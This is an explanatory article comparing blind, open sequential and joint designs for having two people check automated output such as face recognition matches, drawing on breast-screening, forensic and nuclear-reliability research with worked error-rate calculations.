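# Second human checks of automated output: blind, sequential and consensus designs

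## What a second human check is and the three ways to run one

In a second human check, two people examine a result before anyone relies on it. Hospitals ask two nurses to verify a drug dose, breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read the same X-rays, and forensic laboratories have a second examiner go over a fingerprint comparison. Organisations now use the same safeguard for automated output, meaning a match, label, alert or recommendation that a machine produces and people check before use. Face-matching programs, tumour detectors and dosing calculators all produce such output. The first checker is the person who judges the output first, and the second checker judges it afterwards or alongside.

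Suppose a shop camera films a robbery, and a detective sends a still of the robber's face to the police unit that runs the face search software. The software compares this unknown face (the probe image) with a large database of known faces and returns a list of candidates, in many systems with a confidence score beside each (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*). The man at the top of the list has a score of 94 out of 100. He may be the robber or a stranger who looks like him. If the database holds no photograph of the robber, every name on the list is wrong. Two examiners must confirm the match before the detective may act on it.

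Some police forces work in roughly this way. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy, a trained investigator compares the probe with each candidate feature by feature (eyes, ears, hairline, scars), then sends a possible match to other investigators for peer review and to a supervisor for final approval. In Detroit, an examiner who develops a lead must corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign. That rule comes from a police directive attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which ended Robert Williams's lawsuit against the city. The European Union's AI Act requires two people to confirm the results of some systems of this kind. But the New York and Detroit procedures have no explicit rule on what the second examiner may know of the first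 examiner's opinion, which is where the three designs differ.

### The three designs

In **blind verification**, the first checker compares the probe with the proposed candidate and records a decision with reasons. The second checker then receives the same two photographs, with nothing from the first checker attached, and also records a decision. Someone compares the two records only after both are complete. If they differ, the case goes to arbitration, a further judgement by a third person or a group. The definition that fingerprint examiners use, given in the *blind verification* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires hiding the earlier examiner's observed data as well as their decisions and conclusions. Even a circle that the first examiner drew around a scar would therefore break the blind. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to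 medication processes* has a similar rule for medicines, under which each person verifies the item without knowing the colleague's result.

Hiding the first analyst's paperwork does not always make a second check blind. According to the Detroit Police Department (2024), a second analyst reviews the search results only when the first analyst has found a possible candidate. The second analyst can therefore infer the first one's answer from the fact that the case arrived. To make the check blind, a unit would have to send the second analyst some of the candidates that the first had rejected, or send both analysts everything.

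In **open sequential verification**, the second checker sees the first checker's decision before starting. The file may record only "match", or it may also include notes and marks, which affect how the second checker works. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, points out that a mark on one spot of an image lets the next person verify that spot and give less attention to the rest. A general warning that something is wrong means the next person has to check everything. In the face search, a second examiner who finds the left ear and a scar already circled will probably concentrate on those two features. The second examiner then signs, refuses to sign, or sends the case back.

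In a **joint check**, the two examiners sit at one screen, go through the features together and agree on one decision. The nuclear industry calls its version peer-checking. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, reproduces a definition in which two people, working at the same time and place, agree that an action is correct before one of them performs it. Hospital nurses do something similar when one reads a prescription aloud while the other checks the label, and then they swap roles.

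| | Blind verification | Open sequential verification | Joint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the second checker has at the start | Probe and candidate | Probe, candidate and the first checker's decision, sometimes with marks | Probe and candidate, with the first checker alongside |
| When the second checker learns the first checker's view | After recording a decision | Before looking | During the conversation |
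| What goes on record | Two separate judgements | Two judgements, the later one made in knowledge of the earlier | One agreed judgement |
| How a disagreement appears | Two records that differ | A refusal to sign | Often not at all, once the pair has talked it through |

The table omits the machine's score because a unit can show or hide it under any of the designs. "Blind" here means that the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion, though both may still see the machine's score of 94.

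### What can go wrong

Because the checkers are looking for the machine's mistakes, a *miss* is an error they fail to notice, as when the man at the top of the list is a stranger and the examiners confirm him. A *false alarm* is a correct item that a checker wrongly flags, as when the man is the robber and an examiner rejects him. The terms vary between fields. A fingerprint examiner would call the confirmed stranger a false identification, and for a radiologist a miss is a cancer that nobody saw. Under a rule like Detroit's, the second analyst sees only the confirmed candidates, and so can correct a wrong confirmation but not a wrong rejection.

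*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for, as when the first examiner notices the 94, glances at the jawline and confirms. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes a widely used definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People commit an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice. In the face search, confirming the stranger because he tops the list is a commission error. Closing the inquiry because the software returned nobody, when the robber's photograph was in the database, is an omission error. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias more briefly as over-reliance on automated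 recommendations, which covers both. Stewart and Kukucka tested the idea on faces with scores assigned at random, and the scores changed how similar people judged the faces to be, but not whom they picked out.

Automation complacency is a closely related problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. An examiner handling twenty searches and phone calls may therefore be more prone to it than an examiner with a single search.

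*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. For example, the second examiner might spend forty seconds on the pair instead of four minutes because a colleague has already looked and a supervisor will look next. Psychologists first found the effect in physical tasks, where people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others did it with them. According to Cymek, the effect is stronger when nobody can identify or evaluate an individual's contribution, when the partner performs well, and when the contributions duplicate one another. The last condition is built into a second check. But people sometimes work harder in front of others, try to outdo a partner whose results they can compare with their own, or compensate for a partner they think is weak.

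*Anchoring* is judging by adjusting from the first value one has seen. For example, a second examiner who sees that the first rated the resemblance eight out of ten may start from eight, take off a point for the nose and write seven, when a fresh look might have produced a four. Watson and Sides describe a related problem in industrial checks, in which information passed from one person to the next gives the second a false expectation and leads them to overlook the error. The software's 94 can also serve as an anchor.

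Automation bias, social loafing and anchoring can all lead an examiner to sign off on a wrong result, and they need different remedies. Hiding the first examiner's verdict removes one anchor, but the second examiner still sees the score on the screen and knows that somebody else has the case.

### Sequential or parallel, checking or redoing

Cymek calls redundancy *parallel* when everyone works on the task at the same time, as when two people on a flight deck monitor an autopilot, and *sequential* when people take the task one after another. Whether checkers work at the same time is a separate choice from whether they see each other's judgements. An open sequential check is always sequential and a joint check is always parallel, but blind verification can be either, because the two examiners may work a day apart or at the same moment in different rooms. People can even keep their judgements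 separate while standing side by side. The nuclear industry's concurrent verification is intended to work this way, with two people at the same place and time separately confirming the state of a component. The industry's independent verification separates them by time and distance.

Cymek notes that most experiments on redundancy and effort have studied parallel monitoring, so a finding of loafing in one of them may not hold when one person checks a file after another. Checks with the same name can also differ in practice. Watson and Sides give the example of two pairs of operators who follow the same procedure before moving hazardous material. In one pair, both operators carry out the checks in full, separately and at different times. In the other, one operator checks while the other watches, yet the two sign-off sheets could look identical.

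Checks also differ in what the checker does with the machine's answer. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. They distinguish this from *generating* information, as when a nurse recalculates a dose. In their example of a pill count, asking a colleague whether twelve is right encourages them to agree. It is better for the colleague to count the pills without knowing the first count, write the number down, and only then compare the two.

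For the face search, the equivalent of recounting would be an examiner searching the whole gallery without the software, which nobody will do with a large database. Stewart and Kukucka report a partial alternative: some fingerprint examiners, whose software also returns a ranked list, want to remove the scores and shuffle the candidates before anyone compares them. An examiner who chose the robber from a shuffled list, with "none of them" as a permitted answer, would come closer to generating an answer than one who just approved the top entry, although the software would still have chosen the candidates.

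Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude from this that a comparison cannot be fully independent, a point many procedures ignore. A person can make a calculation independently, but nobody can compare two pieces of information without first reading them, and the reading already primes the reader. A designer can only limit how much the checker knows beforehand. By the same argument, anyone who checks a machine's output instead of redoing the task starts from the machine's suggestion.

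They also describe a third activity, the plausibility review, in which people evaluate a result against what they know. The detective might realise, for example, that the candidate was in prison on the day of the robbery. This knowledge helps the detective, but Stewart and Kukucka treat such biographical details as a source of bias when the examiner has them while comparing faces. In New York, the facial recognition investigators compare the faces, and the investigator who requested the search does the background check.

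### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the direct evidence on second human checks comes from breast screening. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and a third settles disagreements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes this as the European standard; in the United States, one reader is the norm. The British programme produces more than two million examinations a year, and its reporting systems let second readers see the first reader's opinion, so researchers can compare blind and open reading on a large scale. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, earlier European guidance recommended blinding, but the latest version recommends it only for research studies.

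Studies from forensic laboratories cover fingerprint and firearms examiners, who compare a mark or bullet of unknown origin with one of known origin. Hospital studies cover checks of drug doses, but loose terminology weakens this evidence. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that only three of the 13 studies in a review of double checking specified whether the checks were independent. Laboratory experiments are better controlled but less like real practice. In Cymek's experiment, volunteers searched artificial mammograms for a letter E among similar-looking Fs, and only one image in ten contained an E. Some volunteers believed that a partner was inspecting the same images on a connected computer, although the computers were not connected.

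Most of this work compares ways of checking human judgements or raw images. Radiologists read X-rays, nurses check a colleague's arithmetic, and Cymek's volunteers had no software proposing an answer. Fingerprint work is a partial exception, because the candidate print often comes from a database search. Applying the findings to automated output requires several assumptions, some safer than others.

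People may check less carefully after a machine, or after a colleague who has approved a machine's match, much as they do after a colleague who has read a raw image. There is some support for this. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students inspect circuit boards either alone or after a robot that had marked the defects it found. Students who followed the robot caught an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone caught 4.2. The sample was 42 students, and the robot stood in for the first checker, so the experiment had no second human in it.

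Another assumption is that two checkers who do not communicate will make independent mistakes, which is less safe to assume with machine output. Two radiologists working blind see the same X-ray, but two examiners working blind on a face search see the same photographs, the software's choice of candidate and often its score. Whatever misleads one examiner may well mislead the other.

The items also have to be about equally hard, and the face search is probably harder. Search software picks out the most similar faces from a very large collection, so its wrong answers are lookalikes. Stewart and Kukucka cite simulated searches in which professional facial examiners erred about 30 percent of the time, on better images than criminal investigations usually yield. The three designs may rank the same for lookalikes as for X-rays, but their error rates will probably differ.

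*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises earlier work in which people checking face-matching software often overturned its correct decisions and missed its real errors, and the software did better without them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people who saw the software's verdict shifted towards answering "match". Both papers cover one person checking the software, so they show how a first checker fails but not how much a second checker would correct.

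## How many errors two checkers can catch

A second checker can correct only what the first missed, so the gain depends on how often both miss the same error. The standard best case is independence, in which the second checker is no more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. In Cymek's example, a person who detects 70 percent of faulty components lets 30 percent through. An equally good, independent second person detects 70 percent of those, so the pair misses 9 percent of the original faults and detects 91 percent, 21 percentage points more than one person alone. A third such person would raise the figure to 97.3 percent, a gain of only about 6 points. In general, if each checker misses a share N of the errors, two independent checkers miss N × N and three miss N × N × N.

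The starting figure of 70 percent is realistic for at least one kind of human work, finding relevant publications. *FAST²* (2017), a paper on software that helps researchers with this task, cites an estimate that one human reviewer finds about 70 percent of the relevant publications.

Independence is a strong assumption. To drop it, replace the second checker's ordinary miss rate with the miss rate on the errors that got past the first:

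*share of errors the pair misses = first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate on the errors the first missed*

If the second person in Cymek's example misses 65 percent of the faults that the first missed, instead of 30 percent, the pair detects 80.5 percent of all faults. If the second person misses all the faults that the first missed, the pair detects no more than the first person would alone.

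Now take the face search again, with invented numbers. The software proposes 1,000 matches, and 100 of them are false. Each examiner wrongly confirms 20 percent of the false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true ones. One examiner working alone would pass 20 false matches and lose 90 of the 900 true ones. Suppose the unit adds a second examiner and requires both to confirm. If the two are independent, the second examiner confirms 20 percent of the 20 false matches that got past the first, and 4 pass. (These are averages, so fractions appear below.)

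### Five levels of dependence

Analysts seldom know how often two people miss the same error, so engineers who estimate risks at nuclear power plants use approximations from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980 draft, completed in 1983). The handbook divides the range from independence to complete dependence into five levels. Each level has a formula for the second person's miss rate on errors that the first person missed, where N is the second person's ordinary miss rate.

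| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed | When N is 20% | False matches that pass | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4 | 171 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8 | 167 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3 | 159 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12 | 131 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20 | 90 |

The last column applies the same formulas to wrong rejections, with N at 10 percent. Under independence, both examiners confirm 81 percent of the 900 true matches, so the unit loses 171. Under high dependence, the second examiner rejects many of the same true matches as the first, so the unit loses only 131. Dependence thus lets more false matches through but saves some true ones. Swain and Guttmann state the general rule that dependence raises the failure rate where one person's success is enough, as in stopping a false match, and lowers it where everyone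 has to succeed, as in confirming a true match.

All five formulas have the form N + d(1 − N), where d is the fraction of the distance from N to 1 that the miss rate has moved. Its five values are 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. When two checkers have equal miss rates, d is also the correlation between their misses. A unit that knew the right answers could calculate d from its own records. If N is 0.2 and the second examiner confirmed 12 of the 20 false matches that the first had confirmed, the miss rate on those is 60 percent and d is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5, which is high dependence.

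The formulas are less precise than they look. Swain and Guttmann called the values interim and wanted analysts to use real data wherever it existed. In an earlier scheme they had put the three middle levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to certainty, but they dropped it because the step from zero to low dependence changed the results far too much. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the same formulas from the 1983 edition (THERP is the handbook's method) and point out that the values never had a documented technical basis, though analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. They estimated d from students who started up a simulated reactor, and got values from about 20 to 100 percent for eight pairs of consecutive actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and the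 same student performed both actions in a pair, so the results are weak evidence about two checkers.

The formulas can also give impossible answers when the checkers differ in skill. If the first examiner confirms 20 false matches and the second confirms only 10, they can have at most 10 in common, so any d above about 0.44 is impossible. In a related criticism, Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, compared the handbook's levels with dependence in probability theory and found that the levels do not consistently span the range.

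When people check a colleague's routine work one after another, Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence, meaning that the second checker misses about half of what the first missed. They give no credit for a third checker, reasoning that later checkers do not expect to find anything wrong and may regard the job as make-work. They based these recommendations on expert judgement, extrapolating from factory inspection and their own experience in weapons production.

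In one experiment, inspectors of electronic assemblies found 45 percent of the defects in the first inspection and another 15 percent or so in each of the next two. If the inspections had been independent and equally good, the second would have found about 25 percent more. The shortfall corresponds roughly to a d of 0.4, a little under high dependence. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so the result may not hold for routine inspections.

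Complete dependence can occur even where the paperwork records two checks. Swain and Guttmann watched an assembler tighten a part while an inspector looked over his shoulder. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct setting in his own instructions and read the meter, but he asked the assembler what the setting should be. The assembler then watched the inspector's face, not the meter, until the inspector said the setting was fine. An analyst who credited that inspector with catching 90 percent of wrong settings would have underestimated the number that got through by a factor of ten.

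Dependence also matters to the old objection that social loafing by the first person cancels the benefit of a second check. Swain and Guttmann call this a misconception and know of no case in nuclear work where the loss outweighed the gain. In the face search, they would clearly be right if the examiners were independent, because the first would have to confirm every false match for the pair to pass 20, as many as one careful examiner would. Under high dependence, the first examiner's miss rate only has to rise from 20 to 33 percent for the pair to pass that many, or both examiners' rates to about 31 percent.

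### Combining the decisions

Requiring both examiners to confirm a match means that either can reject it. The opposite rule accepts a match if either examiner confirms it. Under majority rule, a third examiner judges only the matches on which the first two disagree. *FAST²* describes this as the simplest form of majority vote for people screening research papers, and notes that it needs at least three people and at least doubles the work.

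With independent examiners, the 1,000 matches come out as follows.

| Rule | False matches that pass | True matches lost | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 20 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Both must confirm (either may flag) | 4 | 171 | 2,000 |
| Either may confirm (both must flag) | 36 | 9 | 2,000 |
| Third examiner settles disagreements | 10.4 | 25.2 | 2,194 |

Under majority rule, a third examiner decides the 194 cases on which the first two disagree, 32 false matches and 162 true ones. The third examiner wrongly confirms 20 percent of the 32 false matches, which adds 6.4 to the 4 that the first two both confirmed. The third also wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 162 true matches, which adds 16.2 to the 9 that both rejected. These figures assume that the third examiner is as independent as the other two, which depends on how the unit runs its arbitration.

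Majority rule stops more false matches than a single examiner and loses fewer true ones. Requiring both examiners to confirm stops another 6.4 false matches but loses 146 more true ones, or about 23 for each false match stopped. That may be justified if a false match could put the wrong person in jail, but it is harder to defend if a false match only leads to a wasted phone call.

When the machine is more accurate, requiring a second examiner to confirm each match loses more true matches for every false one it stops. If only 10 of the 1,000 matches were false, two examiners would stop 1.6 more false matches than one does, and lose 89 more true ones. A unit with good software therefore has more reason than a unit with poor software to send disagreements to a third person, provided its examiners still reject 10 percent of true matches.

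Examiners could also rate how alike the two faces look instead of answering yes or no. Suppose the unit averages two examiners' ratings and applies the cut-off that each would have used alone. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the examiners' errors are independent, averaging reduces the spread by a factor of about 1.4. The unit then accepts about 12 false matches and rejects about 31 true ones, which is close to the result of majority rule with three examiners.

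Some experimental evidence supports averaging people's judgements when they search raw images without a machine's proposed answer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, Jennifer Corbett and Jaap Munneke showed 16 people with no screening experience simulated baggage scans for half a second each, then combined the judgements of pairs who had worked separately. The pairs detected more rare objects than individuals did and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Combining judgements also improved detection when 18 volunteers looked for tumours in mammograms.

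### Why blind checkers still miss the same errors

Swain and Guttmann's account of dependence suggests that blind verification alone cannot make two checks independent, though it is often described as doing so. They separate direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task affects the next, from common-cause dependence, in which something else affects both. If a second examiner reads "match" in the file and expects to agree, that is direct dependence, and hiding the file removes it. Common causes remain, such as the photographs and score that both examiners see or a training course that both have taken. Swain and Guttmann also expect dependence to rise when people are similar in status, training and responsibility.

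Two examiners who never communicate can still make strongly dependent errors if some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 80 of the 100 false matches are easy, and each examiner wrongly confirms 5 percent of them. The other 20 are close lookalikes, and each examiner wrongly confirms 80 percent of those. Each examiner still confirms 20 false matches overall, 4 easy ones and 16 lookalikes. But when both must confirm, 13 false matches pass instead of the 4 expected if their errors were independent, and nearly all of the 13 are lookalikes. That is slightly worse than high dependence in the handbook, even though the blinding is perfect.

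A third examiner helps little if they have the same weaknesses as the first two. If the unit sends disagreements to such an examiner, 18.5 false matches pass, almost as many as the 20 that one examiner would pass alone. The third examiner often votes the wrong way on a lookalike because most examiners get that lookalike wrong.

The unit might not notice the extra errors, because the two examiners seem to agree more often. Independent examiners would disagree on 32 of the false matches, but these two disagree on only 14. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) covers a real case in which pairs of people reviewed a machine's readings of images from tables. The two reviewers disagreed on 8.9 percent of the images they both saw, so at least one was wrong each time. The paper treats 8.9 percent as an acceptable error rate on hard images and concludes that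 a second reviewer is unnecessary. However, that percentage leaves out every image on which both reviewers entered the same wrong label.

How much a second look can help depends on why people miss things. A *chance* error is one the same person might well not repeat, such as skipping part of the image. A *systematic* error comes from the item itself or from a fixed habit, so it tends to recur. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the share of each, which they call stochastic and deterministic errors, in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*. They asked online volunteers to find a letter T among Ls, and each volunteer saw every display twice, at random points in the session.

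In one version, with 18 letters on the screen, the volunteers missed 41 percent of the Ts the first time and 36 percent the second time. They would have missed the same 15 percent of Ts both times (0.41 × 0.36) if every miss were due to chance, and the same 36 percent if every miss were systematic. They actually missed 20 percent of the Ts both times, which is much nearer to the figure for chance. Across versions of the task, Wolfe and colleagues estimated that between 11 and 30 percent of the misses were systematic. In the handbook's terms, the 18-letter result gives a d of about 0.2, between moderate and high dependence.

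Because the same person looked both times, the experiment does not show how well a second person would do. A colleague with different habits might catch an error that one volunteer made twice, but would also miss an item that misleads everybody. Wolfe and colleagues found no displays that most of the volunteers missed, but they thought their study was probably too small to detect any but the largest effects of this kind. They also describe an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues that used a mottled background resembling a breast X-ray. The letters systematically missed in that experiment were the faintest ones, though they were still visible.

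A larger share of errors is probably systematic in face matching than in letter search. The volunteers overlooked a T that they would have recognised at once if someone had pointed to it. An examiner who confirms a lookalike has usually looked at both faces and wrongly decided that they match. Wolfe and colleagues class such mistakes as decision errors, which can come from inadequate expertise or an ambiguous image. A second examiner with the same training and the same image has no obvious advantage over the first.

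Swain and Guttmann illustrate the difference with a person checking their own tax return. Someone who waits a day and redoes the sums from scratch is unlikely to repeat an arithmetic slip, but will probably misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way again. Separating two checks, in time or between people, works well against slips, but catching misreadings requires a checker with different information or a different method.

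Two equally accurate checkers can make a good pair or a poor one, depending on how often they miss the same errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on errors planted in astrophysics papers. Systems with similar detection rates caught different sets of errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. Two of the best systems were almost uncorrelated on mistakes in citations and numbers, the kinds of error that each was best at finding. Corbett and Munneke used a simple search task to identify the volunteers whose judgements differed most, paired them on that basis, and found that the same pairings improved detection in a separate search for weapons.

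## Blind verification: hiding the first decision

In blind verification, the second checker does not know what the first decided, which removes one source of dependence between them. In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified a fingerprint on evidence from a bombing in Madrid, and the reviews that followed recommended blind verification. According to Suchma (2011), in *The Scientific Process of Blind Verification*, the FBI and other forensic laboratories have since introduced it for fingerprints, questioned documents, firearms and trace evidence. Suchma, who worked at the FBI Laboratory, concedes that there is no simple answer to whether the change improved the results. The answer depends largely on how well the procedure hides the first decision and on what happens when the two checkers disagree.

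### The procedure

A face search unit could run a blind check in five steps.

1. A coordinator chooses the cases, under a rule that the unit fixed beforehand. The selection includes candidates that the first examiner rejected or could not decide about, along with the confirmed ones.
2. The coordinator strips the file. The first examiner's decision, notes, marks and confidence rating come out, and clean copies of the two photographs go in.
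3. The coordinator assigns a second examiner, by rota or at random, and does not reveal who went first.
4. The second examiner records a decision, the reasons and a confidence rating, and the system locks the entry.
5. The coordinator compares the two records. If they differ, the case goes to arbitration, and both original judgements stay in the file.

The US Army's criminal investigation laboratory tried something close to this in live casework. *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes six months in which the laboratory's fingerprint examiners blindly verified every comparison conclusion, whatever the first examiner had decided. The verifier received only the crime-scene print and the known prints that a colleague had compared with it. The laboratory withheld the colleague's marks and conclusions, whether the known prints came from a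 database search, and whether they belonged to, for example, the victim. The two examiners then compared conclusions and resolved any difference under the laboratory's usual procedure.

The verifier could still ask for information relevant to reading the print, such as the surface it came from. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, all with known answers. The examiners made six false identifications, on five crime-scene prints. Four of these prints came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with glue vapour and light grey powder, and images of this kind often showed some or all of the ridges as light instead of dark. A verifier may need to know about such a treatment to read the print correctly. In a face search, the equivalent might be the date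 of the candidate's photograph, since faces age.

The terms an organisation uses don't reliably show whether it follows these steps. In the Dutch breast-screening literature, "independent" double reading means that the second reader knows the first reader's opinion, as Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) explain in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. An auditor who saw "independent second reading" in a Dutch protocol could easily assume the opposite.

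### How the first decision leaks out

A first reader's opinion that is hidden by software may still be available elsewhere. When English breast-screening staff switch on blind reporting, the computer shows "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, but the second reader could still look it up in the woman's paper notes. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper and colleagues think this was rare, because readers have too many mammograms to get through.

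Other programmes have relied on second readers to avoid looking at the first decision. According to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, when Dutch radiologists still read mammograms on film, second readers tried not to see the first opinion before deciding, but they were not fully blinded because that would have been too complex in practice. In Scotland, the second reader starts blind but may choose to see the first reader's opinion. De Vries and colleagues, in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 sets of Scottish mammograms and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves.

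The data could not show which second readers had looked at the first decision. However, if both readers had always worked blind, agreement between two people should not have depended on who read first. It did for four of the ten readers whom de Vries and colleagues could test. A system that lets second checkers see the first decision should at least save their own judgement beforehand and record when they look.

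The way a case reaches the second examiner can also reveal the first decision. If the first face examiner brings over a file and asks for a second look, the second examiner can guess that their colleague thinks it is a match, because examiners would rarely bring over a candidate they had rejected. In a small unit, the second examiner may also know who was on shift and how that person usually decides. Having a coordinator assign the cases removes the first clue but not always the second.

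Two checkers who are blind to each other can still both be influenced by a third person's opinion. In the Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied, the mammographer who took the images noted whether she would recall the woman, meaning invite her back for further tests. Both radiologists could see this note, so it could have led them to make the same error.

The most serious leak of the first decision occurs under Detroit's rule for face searches, which sends the second checker only positive decisions. Under the guidelines that Ulery and colleagues describe, American fingerprint laboratories had to verify identifications but could choose whether to verify other conclusions. Ulery and colleagues write that the verifier must receive a mix of conclusions for the check to be truly blind.

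In the face search example from the previous section, one in ten of the 1,000 proposed matches is false, but among the 830 that the first examiner confirms, only about one in 42 is. A second examiner who knows that they receive only confirmed matches therefore has good reason to expect a match, even if the file contains only two photographs.

If the unit sends on all 1,000 cases, the second examiner cannot infer the first decision from the fact that a case was sent. This requires 170 more judgements than sending only the 830 confirmations. Adding only a few rejected cases would not be enough. If the unit mixed in 20, the second examiner could still be 98 percent sure that the first had confirmed any given case.

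In practice, few laboratories seem to hide the first decision completely. The firearms subcommittee of OSAC, a body that develops forensic standards in the United States, writes in *Blind Verifications Assessment* (2025) that most laboratories' attempts at blind verification "are not 100% blind", and it asks researchers how blind a check needs to be. This matters for research too, because a study will tend to underestimate the effect of hiding the first decision if some of its "blind" checkers knew it.

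### What blinding changed in English breast screening

Cooper and colleagues examined the screening records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. Human readers had judged the X-rays without automated suggestions. For 34.2 percent of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided whether to recall the woman.

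Blinding made almost no difference unless the first reader had recalled the woman. In those cases, second readers disagreed with the first reader 38.6 percent of the time when blinded and 33.0 percent when they could see the first decision. Among women the first reader had not recalled, second readers recalled about 1.7 percent either way, a figure calculated from the totals that Cooper and colleagues give.

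A likely reason for this asymmetry is that first readers recall only about one woman in twenty. Because a recall is rare, it suggests there is something to find, and the second reader may keep looking until they find it. "No recall" is the usual decision, so it gives the second reader little information. This explanation is a guess, because Cooper and colleagues did not measure how second readers used the first decision.

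When an open second reader copies a recall, the case usually skips arbitration. A blind second reader is more likely to disagree, and a third reader or group can then cancel the recall. The results fit this account. After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96 percent of women under blind reading and 4.16 percent under open reading, a difference of two per 1,000. The *positive predictive value*, the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer, was 22.1 percent with blind reading and 20.6 percent with open reading.

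*Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers that the screening finds. To calculate it, Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed within three years of a clear screen. Sensitivity was 82.4 percent for blind reading and 82.6 percent for open reading, a difference that chance could easily explain. Blind reading was therefore associated with slightly fewer unnecessary recalls and no measurable change in the number of missed cancers.

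It is less clear that blinding caused the difference in recalls, because centres chose their own method. Of the 43 centres, 23 used open reading, 14 used blind reading and six used both, so the study mostly compares one set of centres with another. The centres that used blind reading may have had more experienced readers or served different populations.

The first readers' results suggest that the centres differed. The first reader decides before the second, so blinding the second reader should not affect the first reader's decision. But first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09 percent against 5.35 percent). By the paper's totals, 15.8 percent of the women they recalled at those centres had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent elsewhere. That gap of 1.3 points existed before any second reader had looked, and the final gap was only 1.5 points. First readers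 may have changed their habits because they knew whether a colleague would see their decision, but differences between the centres are at least as plausible an explanation.

Cooper and colleagues adjusted for the woman's age, whether it was her first screen, and differences between readers and between centres. They repeated the analysis on the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres and found similar results. Even at those centres, the method was not assigned at random, because the first reader chose whether to hide the decision and the second could change the setting.

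The finding that second readers copy recalls is better supported. Second readers at blind and unblinded centres did not differ on the women whom the first reader had passed, as they probably would have if the blind centres simply had a different kind of second reader. The first readers' recalls were also more accurate at the blind centres, so the second readers there should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less often.

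### How the rule for disagreements changes the gain

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* summarises another study of human X-ray readings, by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in the Netherlands, which gave a different result. The programme switched between blind and open reading every month, which largely avoided the problem of differences between centres. Sensitivity was 83.1 percent under blind reading and 75.5 percent under open reading. Doctors later found 1.5 cancers per 1,000 screens that the blind readers had missed, compared with 2.1 for the open readers. But blind readers also recalled more women. Under blind reading, 2.6 percent of all women screened were recalled but did not have cancer, compared with 2.2 percent under open reading.

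The Dutch programme had no arbitration at the time. It recalled a woman if either reader wanted her recalled, so the second reader's decision could change the outcome only when the first reader had decided against recall.

Under the Dutch rule, a recall by the first reader is final, so it does not matter if a second reader who can see it copies the decision. The second reader can change the outcome only when the first has passed the woman, and then only by recalling her. If blinding has any effect, it makes the second reader more willing to recall women the first reader passed, which finds more cancers and causes more false alarms. With arbitration, the second reader can also challenge a recall. Blinding can then reduce false alarms, but a cancer that only one reader spotted may be missed if the third reader dismisses it.

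The Dutch researchers later simulated arbitration by asking a third reader to review the cases the first two had disagreed on. The table gives the blind figure first and the open figure second.

| Programme and rule | Women recalled | Cancers found (sensitivity) | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, every disagreement leads to recall | 3.3% / 2.9% | 83.1% / 75.5% | 22% / 23% |
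| Netherlands, simulated third reader | 2.2% / 2.3% | 76.0% / 72.7% | 31.2% / 27.5% |
| England, arbitration in practice | 4.0% / 4.2% | 82.4% / 82.6% | 22.1% / 20.6% |

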